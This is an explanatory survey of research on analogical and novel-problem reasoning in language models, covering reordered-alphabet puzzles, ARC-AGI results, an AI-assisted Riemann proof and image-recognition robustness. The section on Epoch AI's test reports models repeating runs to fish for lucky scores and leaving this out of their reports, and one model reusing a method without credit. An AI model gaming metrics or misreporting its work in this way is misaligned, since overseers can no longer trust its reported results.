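In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Copycat co-creator Melanie Mitchell ran a larger test, with 263 adults recruited online. They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with an ordered list of symbols such as punctuation marks. On the simplest problems, people's accuracy stayed roughly level across all these alphabets, while the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell, most sharply on the symbols.

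The table gives average accuracy over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one. Each row is for a different number of further differences between source and target, such as doubled letters or reversed order.

| Further differences | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
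| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

GPT-3's 33.3% overstates its performance relative to the other scores in that row because it alone excludes the symbol problems. The lower rows are weak evidence about transfer anyway, since people also did badly on those problems with the ordinary alphabet. People's advantage is clear only on the simplest problems. GPT-3 had beaten the Los Angeles students on these same problems, but Lewis and Mitchell's participants did better than those students on the unaltered versions, so how a model compares with people depends partly on which people took the test.

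### Was counting the obstacle?

Lewis and Mitchell first reported a drop in accuracy on reordered alphabets in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) responded to that paper and to Hodel and West's in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that solving these problems requires finding each letter's position in the new alphabet by counting along a list, and language models were known to count badly. If so, GPT-4 might reason correctly about the analogy but miscount and get the answer wrong.

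To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to count, it typically wrote a few lines to look up each letter's position. For the problem above, it found positions 12, 13, 14 and 15 for q a h v, counting from 0, and 17 for m. It then applied the same step of two to f and answered k w b t.

For comparison, 99 people attempted problems with steps of one place, and 97 others attempted problems with steps of two. GPT-4 with code solved 40 of 60 problems of the first kind (67%) and 30 of 60 of the second (50%). Its overall accuracy did not differ significantly from people's, but GPT-4 without code did significantly worse than people. Hodel and West's problems were already public by then, so Webb and colleagues repeated the test with a newly shuffled alphabet. The results were nearly identical, so memory of the published answers cannot explain them.

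The errors partly support the idea that counting was the difficulty. On ten problems that required extending a row by a step of two, the model got nine wrong. In those nine, it assumed a step of one instead of running code to measure it. Other errors don't fit this explanation as well. The model got all 20 problems about repairing an out-of-place letter wrong, although 16 of those answers followed some other valid rule.

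Lewis and Mitchell reject the argument. They write that solving the puzzles requires knowing only which letter comes next, not that b is the sixth letter of the new alphabet. GPT-4 could do this when asked directly, always naming the next letter correctly in the altered alphabets and nearly always the previous one. They add that turning letters into numbers violates the spirit of the puzzles, which Hofstadter designed to exclude arithmetic.

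Their first point is stronger, at least for steps of one place. The objection about the spirit of the puzzles matters less, because finding a way to turn an unfamiliar sequence into a familiar one is a useful part of reasoning. But the experiment by Webb and colleagues changed two things at once. They told GPT-4 without code to give only its answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning at length. Writing out the reasoning, rather than the counting, may therefore explain some of the improvement.

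Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) further tested the counting argument in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* They gave 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine and four language models five easy letter puzzles, then the same puzzles in the Greek alphabet and in an invented alphabet of symbols that began * @ % !. Each puzzle came with the alphabet written out in order.

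| Average accuracy | Latin letters | Greek letters | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o and Llama scored well above the children on ordinary letters but well below them on symbols. In a separate test, the researchers asked the models to name the symbols one or two places away from a given one. Llama did badly at this with symbols, so something like the counting explanation may be right for Llama. Claude did about equally well in all three alphabets, yet its score on the analogies fell from 68% to 46%. It could find a neighbouring symbol when asked, but often failed to do so as one step of an analogy.

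All four models could easily repeat a symbol, as expected of models that handle sameness between nonsense words. They did much worse on "the one before" and "two after", which depend on the order of the new alphabet. Stevenson and colleagues conclude that the models could not build a working representation of a new alphabet on the spot. But they limited each answer to ten tokens, which left no room for intermediate steps. The result therefore applies to models answering immediately, and people might also do worse if they had to answer that way.

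### Moving the blank and swapping the stories

Counting can't explain the most striking result in Lewis and Mitchell's study, which concerns the digit matrices. In the original puzzles, the blank is always the last cell. They moved it to a random position, as in this puzzle, where the answer is 8:

6 6 6

9 9 9

8 _ 8

In another version they left the blank where it was and replaced the digits with symbols. The human comparison group was 301 adults.

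| | Original | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Both models scored higher than people on the original puzzles but far lower once the blank was moved. GPT-4 located the blank correctly in all nine positions of a simple matrix, so misreading the layout does not explain its lower scores. A likely reason is that training gave these models enormous practice at continuing a text from its end. Filling a final blank is a continuation, but filling an earlier one also requires using what comes after it. Moving the blank does not change the rule behind the puzzle, so the drop in scores is good evidence that the models' original high scores depended on something besides the rule.

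Replacing the digits in the matrix puzzles with symbols hardly affected either model. Symbols had sharply lowered performance on the letter puzzles, but there the solver needed to know the symbols' order. Lewis and Mitchell left out the matrices in which digits increase or decrease, since their symbols had no order. The remaining matrices can be solved by noticing which items are the same, so the two results are consistent.

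For stories, they used 18 problems that Gentner and others had published in 1993. In one, a mule called Julius sees some pears, suspects they are rotten and wants to find out, but can't reach them and is disappointed. In the analogous story, Cindy suspects some records are bad and wants to buy them to check, but can't afford them. In the wrong answer, Cindy wants the records, finds she can't afford them and only then decides they are probably boring. Its events are much the same as in the mule's story, but the causes differ, and under Gentner's systematicity principle the causes should decide the match.

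GPT-4 chose correctly in all 18 problems when the analogous story came first, but in only 13 of 18 when it came second. The 245 people in the study scored 78% in either order. The data from Webb and colleagues show the same bias, with 16 and 11 correct, respectively. GPT-4's overall score of 86% was higher than people's, but its preference for the first option is a failure of reliability because it has nothing to do with the stories.

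Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that the analogous story often followed the original sentence by sentence, while the wrong one did not, so a model could choose correctly from that resemblance alone. When they rewrote the analogous stories to remove it, GPT-4's score fell from 86% to 72% and people's from 78% to 70%. GPT-4's score fell further but was still no lower than people's, and Lewis and Mitchell warn that 18 stories are too few to establish a difference. They cite a larger benchmark, with over 1,000 story problems, on which people were much more accurate than the models of the time, especially when the stories had little in common on the surface. According to the review *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), larger models have done better on story analogies, but size helped less as the stories got longer.

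When a journal published Lewis and Mitchell's paper in 2025, its title had become *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models*, which limits the claim to GPT models rather than language models in general. Their experiments measured how often answers were right, and the paper leaves open how people or models arrive at an answer. The experiments therefore don't establish Lewis and Mitchell's conclusion, in a 2025 University of Amsterdam article, that GPT models often rely on superficial patterns and not on deep comprehension.

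### Reasoning models on longer and noisier puzzles

All the models in this exchange are now old, and in most of the tests they had to answer immediately. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left out reasoning models, which can write out the new alphabet, mark the positions and check their answers, much as GPT-4 did with code. The leading models of late 2026 would probably solve nearly all of the simple letter puzzles. Reasoning models also don't seem especially weak at analogy. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports scores of 83% to 91% on questions requiring analogy, compared with 73% to 78% on deduction.

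In *I-RAVEN-X*, Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) made harder matrix puzzles, partly because the standard puzzles and their answers were freely available online. They wrote the puzzles as text, with up to ten panels in a row instead of three and up to 1,000 possible values per attribute instead of 10. For relations that involve arithmetic, the average accuracy of GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B fell from 59.3% on the standard puzzles to 4.4% on the largest ones. The accuracy of two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, fell from 80.5% to 63.0%, with one prompt per puzzle instead of the 21 used for the older models. Much of the earlier models' failure on larger puzzles had therefore disappeared within about two years.

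The reasoning models had more trouble when the researchers made the puzzles noisy. In one version, the researchers gave each panel ten irrelevant attributes with random values. In another, they imitated an imperfect camera by replacing each value with a set of possible values and giving the true one a probability of only 51%.

| Puzzles solved | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 81.0% | 82.8% |
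| Ten irrelevant attributes | 69.8% | 77.0% |
| Uncertain values | 75.6% | 63.0% |
| Both | 17.0% | 23.2% |

Random guessing would give 12.5% accuracy. Either kind of noise alone had a limited effect, but the two together left the models almost unable to solve the puzzles. Camposampiero and colleagues suggest that the prompts may have become too complex, or that the models can't keep track of many uncertain quantities at once. They did not test people on the noisy puzzles, so the results don't show that people would have done better, but they do show that accuracy on a clean description of a problem can be a poor guide to accuracy on a messy one.

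Models can also apply a remembered rule instead of the one in the question. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes a test made of standard problems in which another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had changed a central logical or mathematical rule. In the failures it analyses, models with extra training on reasoning used the familiar rule instead of the stated one. This is the same mistake as answering k w b h in the reordered alphabet.

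More recent models still trailed people on distant analogies in October 2026, when Chen and colleagues published their *ARCANA* test. Each of its 200 puzzles uses coloured grids to represent something from everyday life or physics. In one, ice melts only where it touches hot water, and the number of water cells afterwards equals the number of ice and hot water cells combined. The table counts only answers that were right in every cell.

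| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People (80 students, one attempt) | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.2% |

The models' scores are generous, since a puzzle counted as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. But the researchers left each model at its default amount of reasoning, which may explain some of the large differences between models. Both people and models were more likely to get the grid right if they had recognised what it represented. On puzzles based on pulleys, for instance, Gemini named a suitable analogy every time and solved 67%, while GPT-5.2 never named one and solved none. This suggests that models often had trouble thinking of the source case, as the students with the fortress story did. Stronger models have come out since, so the size of the gap is probably out of date.

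Researchers also use "counterfactual" for questions about what would follow if some fact about the world were different. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and four other models on open-ended questions of this kind. It found all six far from perfect, though they did better on scientific and technical scenarios. A model could answer poorly either because the chain of consequences is long or because it fails to transfer a relation, so these questions provide weaker evidence about analogy than problems that use a reordered alphabet.

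GPT-4 with code did as well on a newly shuffled alphabet as on a published one, so the objection that models merely repeat remembered answers fails. The objection about reliability stands, because a change that leaves the underlying rule alone can still greatly lower a model's score. GPT-4's score fell this way when the blank was moved, and the scores of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 did when irrelevant attributes were combined with uncertain values. Hodel and West's doubt about the comparison with people also stands. They note that adults would outscore children on these puzzles, but nobody would conclude that children can't reason about new problems. Comparing a model's score with people's therefore can't settle whether it has that capacity, and the change in its own score when the convention changes is more informative.

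Counterfactual tests also become less informative as their problems become familiar. Hodel and West's alphabet now appears in several papers, and their problems are on a public website. A tester can easily shuffle a new alphabet, since 26 letters have about 4 × 10²⁶ possible orders, but a developer can just as easily train a model on a million shuffled alphabets. Success would then show a real ability to generalise to any order of the letters, but reordered alphabets would no longer be an unfamiliar kind of problem. To test the model on an unfamiliar kind, the tester would have to change a convention that the developer had not thought of.

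## Puzzles and research problems made to be new

Reordering the alphabet changes only one convention of a familiar puzzle. In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has its own rule, so solving one gives little direct help with the next. He kept some of the puzzles secret so that nobody could train a system on their answers.

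In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it by supplying enough training examples or by writing the knowledge into the program. A pocket calculator is excellent at sums because its designers built in the rules of arithmetic. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. His puzzles therefore require only what a small child knows about objects, counting and simple geometry, and each comes with only a few examples.

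### One puzzle, step by step

Each example is a pair of grids, an input and an output. The solver works out the rule that turns one into the other, applies it to a new input and must get every square right. In one public puzzle, the input of an example has nine squares. Here # is yellow and a dot is black:

```
# . #
. . .
. # .
```

The output has 81 squares:

```
# . # . . . # . #
. . . . . . . . .
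. # . . . . . # .
. . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . .
. . . # . # . . .
. . . . . . . . .
. . . . # . . . .
```

The output is three times as wide and high as the input, so it divides into nine blocks the size of the input. Three blocks are copies of the input and the rest are empty. The copies are at the top left, top right and bottom middle, where the input has yellow squares. The rule is therefore to replace each coloured square with a copy of the whole pattern and each black square with an empty block.

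The new input is orange and has a different pattern:

```
# . #
# . #
# # .
```

It has six coloured squares, so the answer contains six orange copies of this pattern, with empty blocks at the top middle, the centre and the bottom right. In Gentner's terms, the solver drops the colour and keeps the relation between a square's position and a copy's position. The yellow example also fits the rule "always put copies at the top left, top right and bottom middle", but the puzzle's other four examples don't, because their coloured squares are elsewhere.

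### Scores on the first two versions

In a 2024 study from New York University, people solved an average of 64% of the public evaluation puzzles, with up to three attempts per puzzle. GPT-3 had solved none, and the best program in a 2020 competition had solved about 20%. In December 2024 a test version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 88%, at an estimated cost of $4,500 per puzzle. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro reached 90.5% for $11.64 per puzzle.

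Chollet and colleagues released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules or give a shape a meaning that holds only within that puzzle. The people who tried them averaged about 60%, while models at the time scored below 5%. Little more than a year later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

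### Three ways of finding the rule

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had GPT-4o write about 8,000 short computer programs for each puzzle in 2024. Each program was a guess at the rule. His software ran them all on the example inputs, discarded those that gave the wrong outputs and used the survivors to answer. This solved about half of the public evaluation puzzles, far more than GPT-4o solved by answering directly. If each program has a probability p of being right, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of n programs is right is

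1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that writes the right program only once in a thousand attempts would have a 99.97% chance of writing it at least once in 8,000. The method depends on the examples, which let the software discard almost all the wrong guesses without being given the answer.

Another method, test-time training, adjusts the model's weights separately for each puzzle. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues (2024) made exercises from the puzzle's own examples by hiding the output of one and training the model to predict it from the rest. Five examples give five exercises. Rotating and mirroring produces eight versions of each, or 40 in total, and swapping colours gives many more. A model with 8 billion weights, which had already practised on similar puzzles, reached 53% this way. In effect, the method trains the model on variations of the new puzzle, so that the puzzle is no longer so far outside what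 the model has trained on.

Reasoning models such as o3 do much of this work in writing. The model proposes a rule, tries it on an example, and proposes another if a square doesn't fit. All three methods produce candidate rules and use the examples to eliminate the bad ones, as people do when their first idea fails.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games instead of still pictures. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. *VISTA* (2026) reports that the organisers tested 486 members of the public, and that ten newcomers played each game for up to 30 minutes. They kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level.

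A model's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. For each level, the score is

(human actions ÷ model's actions)²

with a maximum of 1. A model that needs 40 actions where people need 20 gets 25% for that level. Trying everything until something works therefore earns almost nothing.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, best at launch | 0.37% |
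| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, keeping its reasoning between moves | 99.9% |

The two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra date from September 2026, six months after the launch. They come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

Some of the early failures were bad analogies. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes ARC Prize's review of 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models repeatedly mistook a new game for an old one, such as Tetris or Pong. GPT-5.5 took one game for Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks, because the screen looked a little like it, and wasted its moves on that theory when the game was actually about combinations of keys. People make this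 kind of mistake too, as did the students who read about a tunnel and then proposed surgery. Unlike those students, the models had not been given a story to draw on, and they produced the source case unprompted, choosing it by its appearance.

In another game, Claude Opus 4.7 found within six moves that one control turned a bucket and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to turn the bucket before pouring. GPT-5.6 Sol also got no further than the first level of this game under the official conditions, but it completed all six levels when OpenAI changed two settings. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the changes let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condense it when it grew too long, and that they tripled its score on the benchmark. The official set-up had discarded that reasoning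 and kept only the notes the model wrote down.

GPT-6 Astra's score depended more on keeping its earlier reasoning than on reasoning at length. It scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none" but earlier reasoning kept, and 62.7% at maximum effort without this memory. The higher score is the fairer comparison with people, since they remember what they were thinking a minute ago. With both memory and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

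The human baseline also seems to have become easier to match. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline at launch was the second-best of the ten players, whereas ARC Prize's September report uses the median of those who completed the level. If the median player takes twice as many actions as the second-best, a model's score can rise fourfold without any change in its play. But the median player would have to take 15 times as many actions to account for the whole rise from 0.43% to 99.9%, so nearly all of the improvement must be real.

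The 99.9% run cost about $18,800. It covered only some of the 135 games, so the cost was at least about $140 per game. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Astra was therefore more efficient than people in actions but not in money.

The best game-playing agents combine written reasoning with programs. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, Astra built tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, added combat rules and moving patrols as it met them, and checked its predictions against what happened on screen. The agent Retrodict, listed on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, must show that a proposed rule reproduces every move so far before it can make another. Tycho, which also tests a program of the rules this way, scored 100% on the public games for $2,986.

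### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Puzzles have a designer who knows the answer. The Riemann hypothesis had been an open problem since 1859, so no answer existed for a model to remember. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and look for the points where it equals zero. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all of these zeros, apart from one family that is easy to locate, have a real part of ½. If he was right, the number of primes below x differs from a standard estimate by at most roughly √x · log x.

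Computers had checked trillions of zeros without finding an exception, but a proof has to cover every zero. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis.

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Because a computer-checked proof can still be a valid proof of the wrong statement, volunteers wrote out the hypothesis in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and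 Mathlib communities, 2026) certified both the statement and the proof the next day, after several proof checkers in different programming languages had accepted the proof.

Almost everything known about who contributed what comes from Alpöge's note. Hot Air's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026) quotes a passage in which he describes a toy setting, a simpler problem where two quite different ideas worked together. He decided to combine them for the real problem and "guided us to the right situation analogous to that toy setting". Claude then went far ahead of him. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) mentions one step that Alpöge credits to Claude, setting the length of a chain of mathematical constructions called theta lifts to the square root of a quantity X. Alpöge admits that he has not mastered some of the mathematics in the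 proof. An attempt to turn the proof into readable text passed 250,000 pages.

The most famous result from AI began with an analogy, and a person chose both the source case and the target case. Claude made the analogy work, in a proof that Alpöge could not fully follow because of its length and the areas of mathematics it used. The students who received a hint about the fortress story were in a similar position, though their task was much easier. The proof is therefore very strong evidence that a model can apply relations from a known case to a new one. It is weaker evidence about whether the model would have thought of the toy setting by itself.

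Others were also working on the problem. In October OpenAI had announced that a model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement and a step toward the full one. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times in *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* that Alpöge's result was several orders of magnitude more shocking. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it months earlier with other mathematicians, who are still working through it.

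### A training method the models had not seen

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that the research group Epoch AI published in October 2026. The group asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a way of improving a language model after its main training, and both did badly. Epoch AI judged them against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method people had recently published in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on this method. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

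By a generous measure, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared results after similar amounts of time. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement.

Both models' reports suggested otherwise. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which vary by chance, and kept the best results. Fable 5 described these repeats in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its report. GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its report.

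Two newer models probably had the human paper in their training data, and they still fell short of it. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of any model by rebuilding part of the published method, without crediting the paper. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method and gave up after several failed experiments. Both had trouble carrying out an idea they already knew, so the first two models might have failed even if they had thought of it. The study therefore can't show whether those two lacked new ideas or the skill to test them.

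It also measured the models against a single human method, chosen because it had worked. Nobody gave human teams the same 3,000 hours to see how many would match it, and many research projects fail. The result is good evidence that these two models could not reliably invent useful training methods in mid-2026, but it doesn't show how far they were behind a typical researcher.

### Right once and right every time

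Finding a proof takes only one success, since Lean rejects the failures, but most everyday uses need a right answer each time. Kelly and colleagues at Google measured this difference in *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026. It has 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had answered wrongly. In an example from Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

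The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and on slightly altered versions of the same question, they averaged 86%. Misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers.

If a model always failed on the same 3% of questions, repeating the questions would leave its score at 97%. If its mistakes were random, its chance of getting a question right k times in a row would be 0.97ᵏ, or 86% for five tries. The drop that Kelly and colleagues found means that the models sometimes fail on questions they can answer, or on very similar ones, which a single try can't reveal.

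The gap between the two measures grows with the number of attempts. For a task that a model completes half the time, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 99.9%, but the chance of ten successes is 0.1%. The same model could look brilliant to a mathematician who keeps the best attempt and useless to someone who has to rely on every one. The second figure is the relevant one when nobody will catch the model's mistakes.

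### Whether it is all interpolation

Critics often respond to such successes by saying that the model is only interpolating within an enormous training set. Interpolation means estimating a value between known ones. For example, someone who knows that a plant was 10 cm tall on Monday and 14 cm on Wednesday may estimate that it was 12 cm on Tuesday. Estimating its height next month would be extrapolation, which is much riskier.

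Taken literally, the claim is false. With many measurements instead of one, a new case is "between" the old ones if it is some weighted average of them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun pointed out in 2021 that this almost never happens when each case consists of many numbers. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to lie between the old ones only if there are more than about

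2^(d/2) ÷ d

of them. For 100 dimensions this is 11 trillion points, and a small photograph has thousands of dimensions. Even an ordinary image recogniser therefore extrapolates in this sense whenever it labels a new photograph.

Critics who say that models only interpolate usually mean it loosely, that models recombine familiar pieces. This claim is hard to refute, because every step in a Lean proof applies a known rule of logic to earlier statements, so any such proof would count as recombination, including one by a person. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said in March 2026 that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If making such a connection counts as interpolation, then saying that models only interpolate does not describe a limit on what they can do.

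A testable version of this claim is that models do well only on kinds of problem they have practised. If so, accuracy should fall as problems get less like the training examples, even when they are no harder for people. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and The Decoder suggests the company may have trained it on similar games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game before its first move, because the game used common mechanics. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older model. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on the genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

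The Riemann proof is the strongest evidence on the other side. Claude had surely trained on a lot of mathematics, but nobody had a finished, verified proof to train it on, and generations of mathematicians with access to the same published tools had failed. To defend even the narrower claim, a critic would need to find an earlier published argument so close to this one that only routine steps remained. Specialists may still look for one as they work through the proof.

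A more direct test would remove a whole subject from a model's training text, then check whether the model can rediscover its main ideas. Success would be strong evidence against the narrower claim. Epoch AI's study was a small test of this kind, since the human method was newer than the models' training data, and its result supports the critics. But the study covered only two models and one method, and the newer models had trouble with a familiar method, which suggests that unfamiliarity was only part of the difficulty.

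### Whether checkable answers make the difference

Models may handle new problems better in mathematics because a computer can check whether they have succeeded. Reinforcement learning needs such a check to determine which answers to strengthen during training. Checking also helps while a model is solving a problem. A chain of 10,000 steps that are each 99.9% reliable has less than one chance in 20,000 of being entirely right, but if a checker catches each mistake as it happens, the model can redo that step and continue.

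AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* says that leading agents perform poorly on open-ended research and calls this an unresolved bottleneck. Agents have done better on tasks that come with a score. A LessWrong post, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, describes a contest to train an image recogniser as fast as possible. Claude Fable introduced new ideas, while two earlier models mostly made marginal changes such as shortening the training schedule. "Specification gaming" in the title means exploiting flaws in how a task defines success.

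But a score is not enough. Epoch AI's task also had one, and the models raised it by repeating runs until they got lucky. Each experiment was slow and expensive, and its result varied by chance, whereas Lean gives the same exact result every time. A board game has a clear outcome too, yet in July Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence of models improving as they repeatedly played the same complex game. Models seem to benefit from a quick, exact check that is hard to cheat and is applied at each step, not only at the end.

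Mathematics also has the advantage that its problems contain everything needed to solve them. A proof is enough to check a candidate inference in mathematics, whereas for the jug of water and alcohol someone first had to mix the liquids and observe the result.

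## Cameras, cars and robots

A word problem or a row of letters is already divided into symbols when a system receives it. A camera supplies only numbers for colour and brightness. A small photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 of them, three for each pixel. No single number represents an object such as a banana, and nearly all the numbers change when a cloud covers the sun, even if the same bananas are still on the table.

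To apply "two and two make four" to a photograph of four bananas, a system must first find the bananas, including one half hidden behind another. If it finds each banana 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it finds all four only 0.95⁴ of the time, or 81%. The other 19% of the time, it misses at least one, and adding correctly won't fix that. Finding the objects isn't enough by itself, since the network that divided matrix puzzles into objects still failed on most puzzles with unfamiliar values.

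### New photographs of familiar things

For most of the 2010s, researchers used ImageNet to measure progress in object recognition. It contained about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, plus others for testing. In 2019 three groups published tests of how well networks trained on ImageNet recognised objects in different photographs.

Benjamin Recht and colleagues made the smallest change. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, they collected 10,000 new photographs, called ImageNetV2, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers were still roughly 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on them than on the original test set. The drop disappeared when the researchers kept only the photographs that human raters had most readily matched to their labels, so the main set was probably a little harder than the original. But Vaishaal Shankar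 and colleagues (2020) found in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* that trained human labellers were equally accurate on both sets.

Andrei Barbu and colleagues built ObjectNet by asking people to photograph household objects at home, in unusual positions, from unusual angles and in unexpected rooms. A chair might be lying on its back in a bathroom. The unexpected rooms removed a likely shortcut, since a network can often guess that an object is a frying pan from the cooker beneath it. On the 113 categories that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, the networks' accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet.

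Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich built a test, ImageNet-C, that degrades photographs without changing the scenes in them. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and electronic noise, each at five strengths. ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, correctly classified 76% of clean photographs and about 39% of the corrupted ones.

These networks had therefore learned to recognise objects partly by features that a new angle or a little fog could remove. The networks are old, so the size of these drops doesn't measure how current ones perform.

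### Why better networks did better on both

AlexNet, which started the boom in neural networks in 2012, fell from 56.5% accuracy on the old photographs to 44.0% on the new ones. PNASNet, one of the best networks in the study, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, so its lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. Recht and colleagues had suspected that years of competition on one test had produced networks suited only to that test, but in that case the newest networks should have lost the most accuracy on the new photographs.

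John Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same pattern across many pairs of test sets. For each pair, one line fitted networks of different designs and sizes:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new images) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on old images) + b

Here a and b are constants for that pair of test sets. The function Φ⁻¹, from the statistics of the bell curve, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 98% to 99% is a larger step than going from 50% to 51%. An engineer who knows the line can predict a network's score on the new images from its ordinary test score, but finding the line requires first testing several networks on the new images.

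This seems to conflict with the result for the 100 copies of BERT, whose ordinary scores did not predict how they would do on rearranged sentences. Part of the explanation is that a line fitted to networks scoring between 50% and 90% is little help in predicting differences among networks with almost the same score. The kind of shift matters too. The rearranged sentences were chosen to defeat a particular shortcut, whereas ImageNetV2 was meant to resemble the original test. Miller and colleagues also found exceptions among images. For scans of tissue from a hospital missing from the training data, and for some kinds of corruption, accuracy on old images was much less useful for predicting accuracy on new ones.

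Even where the line held, it ran below the line of equal accuracy. Ordinary progress raised both scores without closing the gap quickly.

### Learning from pictures and captions

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which learned from 400 million pictures and the text that accompanied them on the internet. CLIP has one network that turns a picture into a vector and another that does the same for text. Training used batches of 32,768 pairs and adjusted the weights so that each picture's vector lay closer to that of its own text and further from those of the other texts. CLIP can classify a photograph without any labelled examples from ImageNet. It compares the photograph's vector with those for phrases such as "a photo of a banana" and "a photo of a lemon", then picks the closest.

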